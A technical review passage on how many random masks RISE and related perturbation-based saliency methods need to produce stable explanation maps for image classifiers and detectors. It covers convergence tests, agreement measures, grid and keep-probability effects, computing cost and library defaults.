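Brunke and colleagues ran RISE on each photograph with three independent sets of up to 32,768 masks each, about four times the 8,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same type of network. Each map explained the class that ResNet50 scored highest. As they added masks, Brunke and colleagues measured the L2 distance between each pair of maps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. They counted an image as converged if the largest of the three distances was below 2,000.

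The three final maps for a photograph of a bull mastiff were nearly indistinguishable by eye, but after 8,000 masks some pairs of runs were still more than 2,000 apart. Runs converged within 32,768 masks for only 389 of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Brunke and colleagues conclude that convergence is not guaranteed for most of the images they analysed.

The figure of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set the threshold at the peak of a histogram of distances for 1,000 photographs, then checked by eye that maps below it looked good. A histogram has images on both sides of its peak, usually with more than half above it if there is a long tail of large distances. A threshold chosen this way would reject about the same share of images even after a million masks, because all the distances shrink in proportion to 1/√N and the peak moves down with them.

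"Did not converge" means that the maps were not within a chosen distance of each other after 32,768 masks. Class probabilities are bounded, so the average approaches its target for every image if sampling continues. If an image's runs are 4,000 apart after 32,768 masks, they should be 2,000 apart after about 131,000. Brunke and colleagues did not use more masks because they considered it computationally infeasible.

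They also do not state the scale of the distance. Two maps of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √50,176 = 224, so the threshold must be on another scale. Multiplying the probabilities by 255, the usual maximum pixel value in image files, does not explain the threshold either. At p = 0.5, the variance of one term in RISE's average can't exceed 1, so after 32,768 masks the standard error at any pixel is at most 0.0055. The typical distance between two runs is then at most about 1.75, or about 450 when multiplied by 255, so practically every image would pass.

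The numbers make more sense if each map was first stretched so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 255. Brunke and colleagues stretched their maps to a common range for display, but they don't mention doing so before measuring distances. On the 0 to 255 scale, a distance of 2,000 is a typical difference of 8.9 grey levels per pixel, or 3.5% of the map's range. This standard is so strict that two maps with a correlation of 0.98 would just fail if the values in each had a standard deviation of a fifth of its range.

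Stretching also changes which images fail. It magnifies the noise in maps whose highest and lowest values are close together. An absolute distance between unstretched maps would instead be larger for images with high masked scores, because coverage error grows with the score. A photograph that scores high under almost every mask does badly on both measures.

### The goldfish

The clearest failure was a photograph of several goldfish. Its three maps never came close to the threshold at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.1 they reached it only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues suggest that when half the image is visible, at least one fish is very likely to be in view, so every masked copy gets a high score. Hiding more of the image makes the score depend more on each fish.

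A simplified case supports this explanation. Suppose there are four fish, each filling one cell of the grid, and the model returns 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. With zero-one masks, the variance formula gives these values after 32,768 masks:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fish is visible | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Target value of a fish cell | 0.90 | 0.90 |
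| Target value of a background cell | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Difference between fish and background | 0.056 | 0.59 |
| Standard error at a background cell | 0.0050 | 0.0091 |
| Difference divided by standard error | 11 | 65 |

The noise nearly doubles at p = 0.1, but the contrast grows tenfold. In this example, an absolute distance between maps would therefore grow, while a distance between stretched maps would shrink. The maps for the real photograph converged at p = 0.1, which is some further evidence that they were stretched. It isn't proof, because a real classifier probably becomes much less confident when it sees only a tenth of the image, which would also reduce the absolute noise.

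Even at p = 0.5, the difference between fish and background in the four-fish example is 11 times the standard error, so someone looking at the map would easily find the fish. An image's maps can therefore fail a strict test of agreement between runs and still show what the user wants to know.

Brunke and colleagues then tested the goldfish photograph with five keep probabilities (p) from 0.1 to 0.9 and four grids from 5 × 5 to 11 × 11, repeating each combination three times. None of the runs with p = 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 converged. The combinations that did converge gave noticeably different maps. In a separate test on photographs of a Yorkshire terrier and a pug, they kept p fixed and increased the grid from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7. The average distance between runs rose for one photograph and fell for the other. They found no sign that the best grid depends on the size of the object.

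A user searching for settings that converge must therefore run each candidate several times, and may still end up with two stable maps that disagree. Brunke and colleagues regard both this and the effect of the baseline image, described earlier, as problems in their own right. They conclude that input perturbation methods are unreliable for understanding the predictions of image classifiers and that the current ones should not be used in practice.

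The convergence test depends too much on its threshold to justify that advice. The changes with the baseline, keep probability and grid are a better reason for caution, but they are differences between target maps, not sampling noise. The test does show that the number of masks needed for a given level of agreement varies from image to image, so a fixed number such as 8,000 gives much more stable maps for some photographs than for others. This is consistent with the steady averages of Petsiuk and colleagues, which combine easy and difficult images.

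### Choosing a measure of agreement

Researchers use several measures to compare repeated maps, and they can give different impressions of the same runs. The two runs on the four-cell photograph, which put the same patch of grass first and last, show how some of them behave:

| Measure | Value for the two runs | Value for identical maps | Changes that do not affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.89 | 0 | Adding the same amount to both maps |
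| Pearson correlation | −0.12 | 1 | Brightening or stretching either map |
| Spearman correlation | −0.20 | 1 | Any change that keeps the order of the cells |
| Kendall's W | 0.40 | 1 | Any change that keeps the order of the cells |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the values in two maps follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Kendall's W summarises the agreement among any number of rankings. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. *SAM* (2020) uses SSIM to compare heat maps made from different random seeds, though its maps come from optimised masks.

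Correlations avoid the problem of unknown scale, but they depend on how much the target map varies. If the target is nearly flat, a small amount of noise can bring the correlation close to zero. Rank correlations also give full weight to the order of background pixels, even though that order may be random and of no interest to the user.

Kendall's W needs careful interpretation because its value depends on the number of runs. For m runs, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). The two runs on the four-cell photograph have a correlation of −0.2, yet W is 0.40. With ten unrelated rankings, W averages 0.1 instead of 0.

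Two studies from 2026 apply such measures to LIME. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* defines consistency as the average Spearman correlation across all pairs of runs that use the same image, classifier and division into patches, but different random samples. The patches have to be fixed so that every run scores the same regions.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images, also with fixed patches, and measured agreement on the ten patches with the largest average weights. Mean W was 0.889 for ordinary LIME, 0.852 for the variant LILI and 0.723 for the variant LIME-G. These values correspond to average Spearman correlations of about 0.88, 0.84 and 0.69. The choice of method or variant can therefore substantially affect agreement between runs even when the patches are the same. These figures cannot be used to predict agreement for RISE, which has no fixed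 patches, and they leave out the weaker patches, where the order is most likely to be random.

High agreement between runs does not make a map more accurate. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), a variant of RISE with irregular cells improved the accuracy of maps made with large occlusions, but its results were slightly less consistent in most cases.

### Agreement as the number of masks grows

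Measuring agreement at several values of N shows whether the noise shrinks at the predicted rate. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) reports such measurements for a method that uses RISE's masks to explain why a model places two photographs, or a photograph and a caption, close together or far apart. The model turns each item into a vector, and the method records how the distance between the vectors changes when a mask hides parts of one photograph.

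The method ranks masks by the resulting distance instead of weighting them by score. It keeps the top 10% and the bottom 10%, and subtracts one group from the other. Meijer and Bos repeated this with different random seeds for three pairs of photographs and measured the standard deviation at each pixel.

At p = 0.5, the value of a smooth mask at a pixel has a variance of about 1/4 × 4/9 = 1/9, so its standard deviation is about 1/3. If each group has n masks and the map is one group's average minus the other's, the theory in the previous section predicts a standard deviation of about √(2/n)/3 at each pixel of the map.

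| Masks drawn | Masks in each group (n) | Measured deviation, three pairs | Predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.139 to 0.140 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.062 to 0.064 | 0.067 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.031 to 0.032 | 0.033 |

The measured deviations fall almost exactly as 1/√N, where N is the number of masks, so using twenty times as many masks reduces the deviation by a factor of about 4.5. The measured values are also within about 8% of the prediction, which uses no information about the photographs or the model.

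The three pairs gave almost the same results because, when a method adds up selected masks without weights, most of the noise comes from the masks themselves and is similar for every image. RISE multiplies each mask by its score, so its noise depends on the image. Meijer and Bos warn that their numbers do not apply even to all uses of their own method. Their default is 1,000 masks, for which the 1/√N rule gives a deviation of about 0.044.

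To separate sampling noise from sensitivity to the image, they also used the same masks throughout when testing how much a map changes after small changes to the photograph.

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, applied RISE to a harder problem, explaining the forecasts of Aurora, a weather model from Microsoft. Their software shows which regions of the globe influenced a prediction, such as the humidity over the Alps. Each mask has 18 × 36 = 648 cells, thirteen times as many as a 7 × 7 grid, and covers one weather variable at a time. The software fills hidden regions with a smoothed copy of the data.

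The software subtracts the average forecast and the average mask, then estimates how strongly the forecast rises or falls with the visibility of each location. A constant added to every forecast therefore adds no coverage error. Under RISE's standard formula, this error would be severe for a quantity like temperature, which is far from zero under every mask.

Koprolin and colleagues drew two independent sets of masks and compared the resulting maps at six mask counts from 32 to 1,024. The mean Pearson correlation between the two maps rose from about 0.06 to 0.68 over that range. Their full set of diagnostics covers only nine case variants, and they call the results preliminary.

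They also report that "self-correlation" rose from about 0.30 to 1.00, without defining the term. It almost certainly compares each map with the final map from the same run, since a value of 1.00 between separate runs would be surprising. A simple model supports this interpretation. If each map is a fixed signal plus noise whose variance is proportional to 1/N, the correlation between independent runs is N/(N + c), where c is the number of masks at which signal and noise have equal variance.

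1. A correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks gives c ≈ 500.
2. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.67 between independent runs at 1,024 masks. The reported value is 0.68.
3. For a map made from the first 32 masks of a run and the final map made from all 1,024, the model predicts a correlation of 0.30, which is the reported starting value of the self-correlation.
4. At 1,024 masks, the final map is compared with itself, and the correlation is 1 by definition.

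The figure of 1.00 therefore contains no information about stability. The useful figure is 0.68, the correlation between two runs. In the same model, the correlation between one run and the target map is the square root of 0.68, or about 0.82, so a single map is somewhat closer to its target than to another run's map.

If the model continues to hold, independent runs would reach a correlation of 0.95 after about 9,500 masks and 0.99 after about 50,000. These figures are rough extrapolations from averages over a few cases, and a forecaster may not need correlations this high. A humidity forecast for the Alps six hours ahead probably depends on a small part of the globe, and noise in the remaining cells lowers the correlation even if the influential regions are already stable.

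## How mask resolution and visible area change the map

A coarse grid hides large parts of an object at once, so each cell has a strong effect on the score and the map stabilizes after few masks. But the map can't show detail much smaller than a cell. With a 4 × 4 grid on a 224 × 224 image, each cell is 56 pixels wide, and two birds side by side may merge into one bright patch. When Brunke and colleagues moved from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 cells on their photographs of dogs, the maps showed more distinct peaks on the individual dogs.

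Finer grids need more masks (see the theory section), and their masks rarely show or hide a whole feature at once. Leaving aside enlargement and random offsets, a feature that fills one cell of a 7 × 7 grid is fully visible in half the masks at p = 0.5. On a 14 × 14 grid it fills four cells, and one mask in 16 shows all of them. On a 28 × 28 grid it fills 16 cells, and only one mask in 65,536 shows them all, so a run of 8,000 masks probably won't include one. This matters most if the model's output depends on the whole feature being visible.

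A finer grid doesn't always give a better map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports RISE's deletion scores for four networks on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured goods, using grids of 8, 16 and 32 cells a side. All four scores were worse at 16 than at 8, and one rose from 0.656 to 0.989. All four improved at 32, but only one was better than at 8. Sampling noise alone would have made 32 the worst setting. But the comparison is weak because it used 200 images for the coarsest grid and 50 for the others, and did not vary the number of masks.

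### Sakowicz's experiments

The most detailed measurements come from Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis submitted at Gdańsk University of Technology in 2021. The variant of RISE with irregular cells, mentioned in the previous section, comes from this work. A master's thesis does not go through a journal's peer review, but this one gives its settings in detail and reports a discrepancy that it could not explain. For RISE, the three main experiments were:

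| Experiment | Photographs | Network | Cells | Keep probability | Masks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | 2 | ResNet50 | 16, 25, 49, 81 | seven values, 0.125 to 0.875 | 5,000 | 17 |
| Smaller comparison | 200 | ResNet50 | 16, 25, 49, 81 | 0.25, 0.5 | 4,000 | 7 |
| Full ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | ResNet50, VGG16 | 49 | 0.5 | 8,000 or 4,000 | 3 |

Sakowicz measures consistency as the average SSIM (structural similarity) between all pairs of maps made with the same settings.

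The parameter grid covers the most settings but only two photographs, one with a single object of each class and one with several. Some of its trends did not reappear in the comparison on 200 photographs, and Sakowicz concludes that the grid may not be very reliable. The larger comparison is therefore better evidence of how resolution and visible area affect the map.

### From 100 to 4,000 masks

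Of those 200 photographs, 58 show more than one object of the explained class. RISE's average results for them, over all four grids and both keep probabilities, were:

| Masks | Consistency (SSIM) | Pointing game | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.623 | 0.517 |
| 250 | 0.984 | 0.704 | 0.544 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.713 | 0.560 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.720 | 0.571 |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.732 | 0.580 |

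The first 1,000 masks produced 86% to 92% of the total gain on each measure. Scores for photographs with one object were higher but improved similarly, with pointing accuracy rising from 0.759 to 0.866.

The noise kept falling at the usual rate even where the consistency column seems to level off. SSIM can't exceed 1, and its shortfall from 1 was 0.0378 at 100 masks, 0.0041 at 1,000 and 0.0011 at 4,000. These values are nearly proportional to 1/N, as the variance of a sampled average should be. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 masks therefore roughly halved the typical error, although SSIM rose by only 0.003.

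The scores of individual photographs settled more slowly. On the 58 photographs, the typical run-to-run deviation of the insertion score fell from 0.054 at 100 masks to 0.019 at 4,000, a factor of 2.8 rather than the 6.3 that the 1/√N rule would give. This is possibly because the score depends on the order of the pixels, and even a small error can reorder pixels with nearly equal values. Extra masks may therefore help a user who needs one reliable map, even if they barely change the averages.

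Sakowicz also observes that maps settle quickly when the grid has fewer than 6 cells a side, but are noisy below 10,000 masks when it has more than 12. Both are rules of thumb from early trials. The finest grid in the main experiments has 9 cells a side, so the thesis does not measure how noise grows on finer grids.

### Sixteen cells and eighty-one

For all 200 photographs at 4,000 masks, RISE's results with the coarsest and finest grids were:

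| Cells | p | Consistency (SSIM) | Pointing game | Deletion score | Insertion score | Run-to-run deviation of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.9987 | 0.773 | 0.112 | 0.630 | 0.010 |
| 81 | 0.25 | 0.9981 | 0.903 | 0.090 | 0.646 | 0.022 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.9996 | 0.713 | 0.126 | 0.628 | 0.015 |
| 81 | 0.5 | 0.9990 | 0.859 | 0.093 | 0.661 | 0.028 |

The finer grid did better on all three accuracy tests at both keep probabilities. Pointing accuracy rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. But the maps were slightly less consistent, and the insertion score of a single photograph varied about twice as much between runs.

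Most of the benefit of a finer grid came before 81 cells. With RISE's usual 49 cells, pointing accuracy was already 0.887 at p = 0.25 and 0.854 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.25, the insertion score was marginally higher with 49 cells than with 81. These results support using a grid of about 7 × 7 over a much coarser one, but provide little evidence about grids finer than 9 × 9.

The best keep probability is less clear. Showing a quarter of the image improved the pointing and deletion results on every grid, but lowered the insertion score on all but the coarsest grid. Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the cells visible. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image*, part of a library of explanation methods, tunes the keep probability automatically by default, so two maps made with default settings may use different values of p and therefore estimate different kinds of target.

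### When less visible area looks less consistent

On all four grids, SSIM was lower at p = 0.25 than at p = 0.5. This seems to conflict with Brunke and colleagues' result for a goldfish photograph, where the maps settled at p = 0.1 but not at p = 0.5. But that photograph is unusual in showing several copies of the same object. Most of Sakowicz's 200 photographs show a single object, so their average can move in the opposite direction.

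The measures also differ. The small constants that prevent division by zero in SSIM can make low-contrast maps look alike. With the usual constants for values between 0 and 1, two maps of pure noise with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.005 would score about 0.95. A high keep probability reduces the contrast between important and unimportant regions, so it can raise SSIM without making the map more useful. In the extreme case described by Sakowicz, p = 1, the first mask already produces the final map, which contains no information about location. Stretching the maps to a common range before the comparison would reduce this effect, but it is unclear from the thesis whether this was done.

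Other results in the thesis support this explanation. On every grid, the deletion, insertion and pointing results varied less between runs at p = 0.25 than at p = 0.5, although the maps themselves were less similar by SSIM. In a separate check with 50,000 masks on a 7 × 7 grid, raising the keep probability from 0.05 to 0.6 lowered SSIM from 0.9992 to 0.9945 but raised the Spearman correlation from 0.9941 to 0.9978. Whether a lower keep probability makes maps more or less stable therefore depends on the measure as well as the image.

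### The model sees more than p suggests

At p = 0.5, a smooth mask lets through half the image's brightness on average, but the model can still use many of the dimmed pixels. Sakowicz dimmed 50 photographs evenly and recorded how the classifier ranked the correct class. At 40% brightness, the class had regained its original rank in 90% of the photographs. The usable area of a masked image can therefore be much larger than p, and stronger blurring at the mask's edges may increase it further.

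A large visible area can also change which features look important. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, maps made with a high keep probability gave some of the lowest values to the dog's eyes and snout, while maps made with a low keep probability did not. Those features also raised the model's probabilities for two other short-faced breeds, the pug and the Shih-Tzu. When most of the dog is already visible, showing its face can add more evidence for other breeds than for the correct one. The network's probabilities must add up to 1, so this lowers the probability of "bull mastiff". Sakowicz suspects that this constraint causes the low values, but did not test a network without it.

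### Feature slicing and saliency misattribution

The position of the cell borders also affects the map. Sakowicz drew 11 irregular cells by hand on a photograph of goldfish, giving each fish its own cell. With the photograph and model unchanged, adding a border through the most salient fish lowered its value, and a different fish became the most salient. Adding a border through that second fish moved the peak back to a part of the first. Sakowicz calls this "feature slicing".

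Splitting an object across cells lowers its saliency values, and a low keep probability p lowers them further. Suppose a model returns 0.8 for a whole fish and 0.2 for half a fish, and nothing else in the image matters. A fish in its own cell gets a value of 0.8. If a border cuts it in two, each half gets the average score over the masks that show that half. At p = 0.5, the other half is also visible in 50% of those masks, so the value is 0.50. At p = 0.125, which Sakowicz used for the demonstration, the value is 0.275.

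If the borders stay in place, slicing changes the target map, so using more masks can't correct it. RISE reduces the problem by using random offsets to move the borders from mask to mask.

Sakowicz uses the term "saliency misattribution" for the credit an irrelevant region gets because it was visible together with an important one. In a demonstration with a dog, a cat and an empty region, raising the keep probability to 0.9 brought the empty region's value for "dog" closer to that of the dog's region. The cat's region gained less because showing the cat lowered the probability of "dog".

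If a model returns 0.9 whenever the dog is visible and 0 otherwise, the dog's target value is 0.9 at any keep probability p. The target value of an irrelevant cell is 0.9p, which is 0.11 at p = 0.125, 0.45 at p = 0.5 and 0.81 at p = 0.9.

Sakowicz's statement that misattribution diminishes as the number of masks grows is true only of the uneven part, which arises when one irrelevant cell happens to appear with the dog more often than another does. This part is sampling noise, which Sakowicz notes is visible in maps with more than about 100 cells. The value of 0.9p remains after any number of masks because it is part of the target, like the 0.475 that each patch of grass received in the four-cell photograph.

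### Irregular cells and a guarantee for each mask

The thesis proposes two changes to RISE, together called VRISE. One replaces the square cells with those of a Voronoi mesh. The program scatters random points over the image, assigns each pixel to the cell of its nearest point, and then blurs the edges. VRISE draws its masks from many different meshes instead of shifting one grid at random.

Maps made from a single random mesh agreed very poorly between runs. Each run's mesh had different fixed borders, so adding masks brought each map closer to a different result. Using more meshes raised the level at which agreement stopped improving with more masks. VRISE needed about 100 meshes to come close to RISE's consistency, and did not exceed it even with a separate mesh for every mask.

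On the 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the results were mixed:

| Test | Network | RISE | VRISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 | 0.0988 | 0.0917 |
| Deletion | VGG16 | 0.0880 | 0.0807 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet50 | 0.6582 | 0.6659 |
| Insertion | VGG16 | 0.5971 | 0.6043 |
| Pointing game | ResNet50 | 0.873 | 0.860 |
| Pointing game | VGG16 | 0.860 | 0.845 |

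Irregular cells helped most when the cells were large. On the 200 photographs, with 16 cells and p = 0.5, they raised pointing accuracy from 0.713 to 0.759, but with 81 cells they lowered it from 0.859 to 0.835. Some of these differences may come from the blur, since Sakowicz could match RISE's smoothing only approximately. In the parameter grid, blur strength affected accuracy more than using Voronoi cells did. The thesis does not show how well square cells would do with a weaker blur.

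The other change guarantees that every mask hides some cells and shows others. A mask that hides or shows everything uses a forward pass but doesn't help locate the important regions. On an s × s grid, the chance of drawing such a mask is p^(s²) + (1 − p)^(s²). For a 3 × 3 grid with p = 0.1, this is about 39%, and the guarantee made the maps converge noticeably faster at first. For RISE's usual 7 × 7 grid with p = 0.5, it is about 4 in a thousand trillion, so the guarantee makes no practical difference.

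### Two meanings of the same symbol

Sakowicz reproduced RISE's ImageNet experiment and reports a deletion score of 0.0988 ± 0.0145 for ResNet50, compared with the 0.1076 ± 0.0005 published by Petsiuk and colleagues. Across both networks, the reproduced deviations for the deletion and insertion scores are between 5 and 29 times as large as the published ones. Sakowicz ruled out the analysis code, the scoring procedure and lower numerical precision as causes, and left the discrepancy unexplained.

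The two numbers probably measure different things. Petsiuk and colleagues report how much the average over the whole dataset changed between three runs. Sakowicz appears to calculate the deviation between runs for each photograph and then average those deviations. Sakowicz describes the figures in one table of the thesis as an "average inter-run standard deviation".

For RISE with 49 cells, p = 0.5 and ResNet50, the thesis gives a deletion deviation of 0.0175 on 200 photographs and 0.0145 on 50,000. If these were deviations of the dataset average and the errors on different photographs were independent, 250 times as many photographs would have reduced the deviation about 16-fold. The small drop is easier to explain by the number of masks, which doubled from 4,000 to 8,000.

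On this reading, 0.0145 is the typical change in one photograph's deletion score between runs. If the errors were independent and similar in size, the average over 50,000 photographs would vary by 0.0145/√50,000, or about 0.00006. The published 0.0005 is larger than that. Using the same masks for every photograph in a run could explain the difference.

The pointing game results are consistent with the same interpretation. Each map is either a hit or a miss, so the standard deviation over three runs is zero if all three agree. If they don't, it is 0.47 with the population formula or 0.58 with the sample formula. Sakowicz's average of 0.043 for ResNet50 would mean that about 7% to 9% of the photographs changed between hit and miss across runs.

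The reproduced insertion score is also lower, at 0.658 instead of 0.727, and the difference in what the deviations measure doesn't explain this. A different blur in the starting image might, but the thesis does not identify the cause.

### What small objects require

Object detectors need finer maps than classifiers because they find several objects in one photograph and draw a box around each. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapts RISE to detectors in a method called D-RISE. D-RISE makes masks the same way as RISE but scores them differently. It compares the detections in each masked image with the original detection and weights the mask by how closely the best match agrees in position, class and confidence.

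Most of the maps they show use 5,000 masks, p = 0.5 and a 16 × 16 grid, while others use a 30 × 30 grid. On a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, a cell is about 91 × 69 pixels on a 7 × 7 grid, 40 × 30 on a 16 × 16 grid and 21 × 16 on a 30 × 30 grid. One of the finer maps is for a backpack that the detector missed, and it still highlights the straps.

The 30 × 30 maps contain more "speckles", which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute to too few masks for that resolution. They chose the settings by weighing computing time against visual quality, and report no experiment that varies the grid or the number of masks separately. D-RISE therefore shows that finer grids can be useful, but not how many masks those grids need.

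As a rough guide, the simple model from the theory section gives a signal at least three times the noise for objects that cover up to about 22 cells, using the plain estimate, p = 0.5 and 5,000 masks. That is 9% of the image on a 16 × 16 grid, but 2.4% on a 30 × 30 grid. If detection scores behave similarly, a small object can have a clear map at 30 × 30 while the map for a large object in the same photograph is speckled.

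A small feature can also stand out on the coarser grid if the detector relies heavily on it. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on photographs in which a coloured dot marked a corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes detected a hydrant where there was none, and the map highlighted the dot.

The maps that average over all detections of a category used 30 × 30 cells for both detectors, with 5,000 masks per image for one and 2,000 for the other, which was slower. Averaging over many objects cancels much of the speckle, so these settings would be less suitable for explaining a single detection.

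## What a stable map costs and what users run

Almost all the computation for a random-mask map goes into forward passes, one for each of the N masks. The noise falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many passes, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE is "heavy in computation".

### From one photograph to 50,000

ResNet50 performs about 4 billion multiply-add operations on one 224 × 224 image, so a map from 8,000 masks takes about 32 trillion. Making a map for each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set takes 400 million forward passes, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds.

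Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, timed RISE with ResNet50 on a Tesla P100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia introduced in 2016. RISE took 46 minutes and 21 seconds for 210 photographs and 3 hours, 41 minutes and 35 seconds for 1,000, or about 13.3 seconds per photograph in both cases. If each map used 8,000 masks, the GPU processed about 600 masked copies a second, roughly half of what its peak arithmetic speed would allow. That rate is plausible, but the maps may also have used fewer masks, in which case 8,000 would take longer.

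At 13.3 seconds each, maps for all 50,000 photographs take 7.7 days on one P100. Three runs, as in the original evaluation of RISE, take 23 days. Halving the noise in every map increases the time for a single run to 31 days.

Sakowicz ran RISE three times and VRISE, the variant with irregular cells, three times. These runs took 2.4 billion forward passes with ResNet50 and another 1.2 billion with VGG16. At 600 passes a second, the ResNet50 passes alone would take one GPU 46 days. Sakowicz did most of the work on several newer GPUs (Tesla V100s) at reduced numerical precision.

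Object detectors are slower. With 5,000 masks on a V100, Petsiuk and colleagues report about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

| Model explained | GPU | Masks | Time per image | With half the noise | With a tenth of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | P100 | 8,000 (assumed) | 13.3 s | 53 s | 22 min |
| YOLOv3 | V100 | 5,000 | 70 s | 4.7 min | 1.9 h |
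| Faster R-CNN | V100 | 5,000 | 170 s | 11 min | 4.7 h |

A faster GPU shortens every time in the table but leaves the ratios between the last three columns unchanged.

Other published timings fall in the same range. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) reports about 5 seconds for 3,000 masks with a small network that plays video games. *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (2021), which proposes a faster search for important regions, reports 8 to 20 seconds per RISE map.

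One set of forward passes can produce several maps. A classifier scores all its classes at once, so explaining a second class only requires weighting the same masks by different scores. The detector times above likewise cover all the detections in an image.

### What batching and lower precision save

RISE scores each masked copy independently, which is why Sarpong and Commey call it "embarrassingly parallel". A GPU can process many copies in one batch, and users can split the masks across several GPUs. This shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of forward passes or the noise.

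Memory limits the size of a batch. At four bytes per value, 8,000 enlarged masks for a 224 × 224 image occupy 1.6 gigabytes, and the masked colour copies of the image occupy another 4.8. DIANNA builds all the masked copies before it divides them into batches, so its memory use grows with N. MindSpore XAI, an explanation library from Huawei, draws the masks for one batch at a time and adds the results to a running total. With that design, using ten times as many masks takes longer but needs hardly any more memory.

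Each pass through the classifier takes less time at lower precision. Sakowicz nearly halved the run time by using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Sakowicz then made maps of 500 photographs at both precisions with the same 3,000 masks, and repeated the test five times. The maps were almost identical, with a mean SSIM of 0.99999. Scores from deletion and insertion tests changed by 0.4% on average, but the largest single change was 26%, so Sakowicz advises full precision for studies of only a few images.

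For most maps, this rounding error is small compared with the sampling noise. The average deviation between runs in those tests was 0.027 at either precision. If 16-bit numbers allow twice as many masks in the same time, the noise falls by about 29%.

### Reused masks and fixed seeds

A program can reuse one stored set of masks for every image. This saves little time because each image still needs its own forward passes. In Sakowicz's measurements, drawing 1,000 small grids on a GPU took about 0.03 milliseconds. At 600 a second, 1,000 forward passes take 1.7 seconds. Enlarging the grids takes longer than drawing them, but running the classifier is still the slowest step.

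With reused masks, the same image and model also give the same map every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The map is no more accurate, because it still contains the error from that particular set of masks. How often each cell is visible is also the same for every image. If a cell is visible in 4,090 of 8,000 masks instead of the expected 4,000, RISE's standard formula inflates its value by about 2% on every image. The error is 0.02 where the value should be 0.9, and 0.002 where it should be 0.1.

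Averaging maps over many images does not remove the coverage error if all the images share the same masks. Someone might average 1,000 maps to find out whether a classifier tends to rely on the centre of a photograph. If a cell's target value is 0.5 on every photograph, zero-one masks at p = 0.5 typically leave a coverage error of about 0.0056 in each map. Averaging shrinks this error to about 0.0002 if each photograph gets fresh masks. With shared masks it stays at 0.0056, and the average map can show a bright or dark patch that comes only from the masks.

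Using the same masks for two maps gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose two versions of a classifier have target values of 0.90 and 0.85 at the same cell of the same photograph. With a separate set of 8,000 masks for each version, coverage error alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.014. With one shared set, both values are off by the same percentage, so the standard error drops to about 0.0006. Sakowicz's precision test relied on this, as did Meijer and Bos's test of sensitivity to small changes in a photograph.

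Fixing the random seed, as Facebook's code does by default, has the same effect as storing the masks. A published seed lets other people reproduce a map exactly, which is useful for checking code, but they have to change the seed to see the sampling noise. DIANNA draws new masks at every call and has no seed argument, so users who run it twice will see slightly different maps.

### What the libraries do by default

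A library's default settings show what users get if they change nothing. They do not show how many users keep them, or whether the resulting maps had settled. The defaults of four libraries differ considerably:

| Library | Masks | Grid | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchRay (Facebook) | 8,000 | 7 × 7 | 6.9 |
| Xplique (DEEL) | 4,000 | 7 × 7 | 4.9 |
| MindSpore XAI | 6,000 | 10 × 10 | 3.0 |
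| DIANNA | 1,000 | 8 × 8 | 1.9 |

The last column applies the simple model from the theory section to an object that covers about a quarter of the image, with the plain estimate and p = 0.5 throughout. Values will differ for real images, but the comparison shows why the number of masks is a poor guide by itself. MindSpore draws 50% more masks than Xplique, yet its signal is weaker because its grid is finer.

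DIANNA's default map takes more than 1,000 forward passes. Unless the user sets the keep probability, DIANNA first tries nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 masks each. It measures how much each class's score varies at each value and picks the value with the largest variation for any class, even if the user wants a different class explained. This search adds 900 passes that don't contribute to the map. Using them for extra masks instead would reduce the noise by about 27%.

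The search is also noisy. A standard deviation estimated from 100 scores is typically off by about 7% if the scores follow a bell curve, so when two keep probabilities give nearly the same variation, the search picks between them by chance. Users who set p themselves avoid this.

Users have less choice in MindSpore, where they can change the batch size but not the number of masks, the grid or the keep probability. MindSpore also shifts the enlarged grid by at most 10 pixels, although a cell is about 23 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image. Cell borders therefore fall in fewer than half of the possible positions, which may leave a pattern that more masks would not remove.

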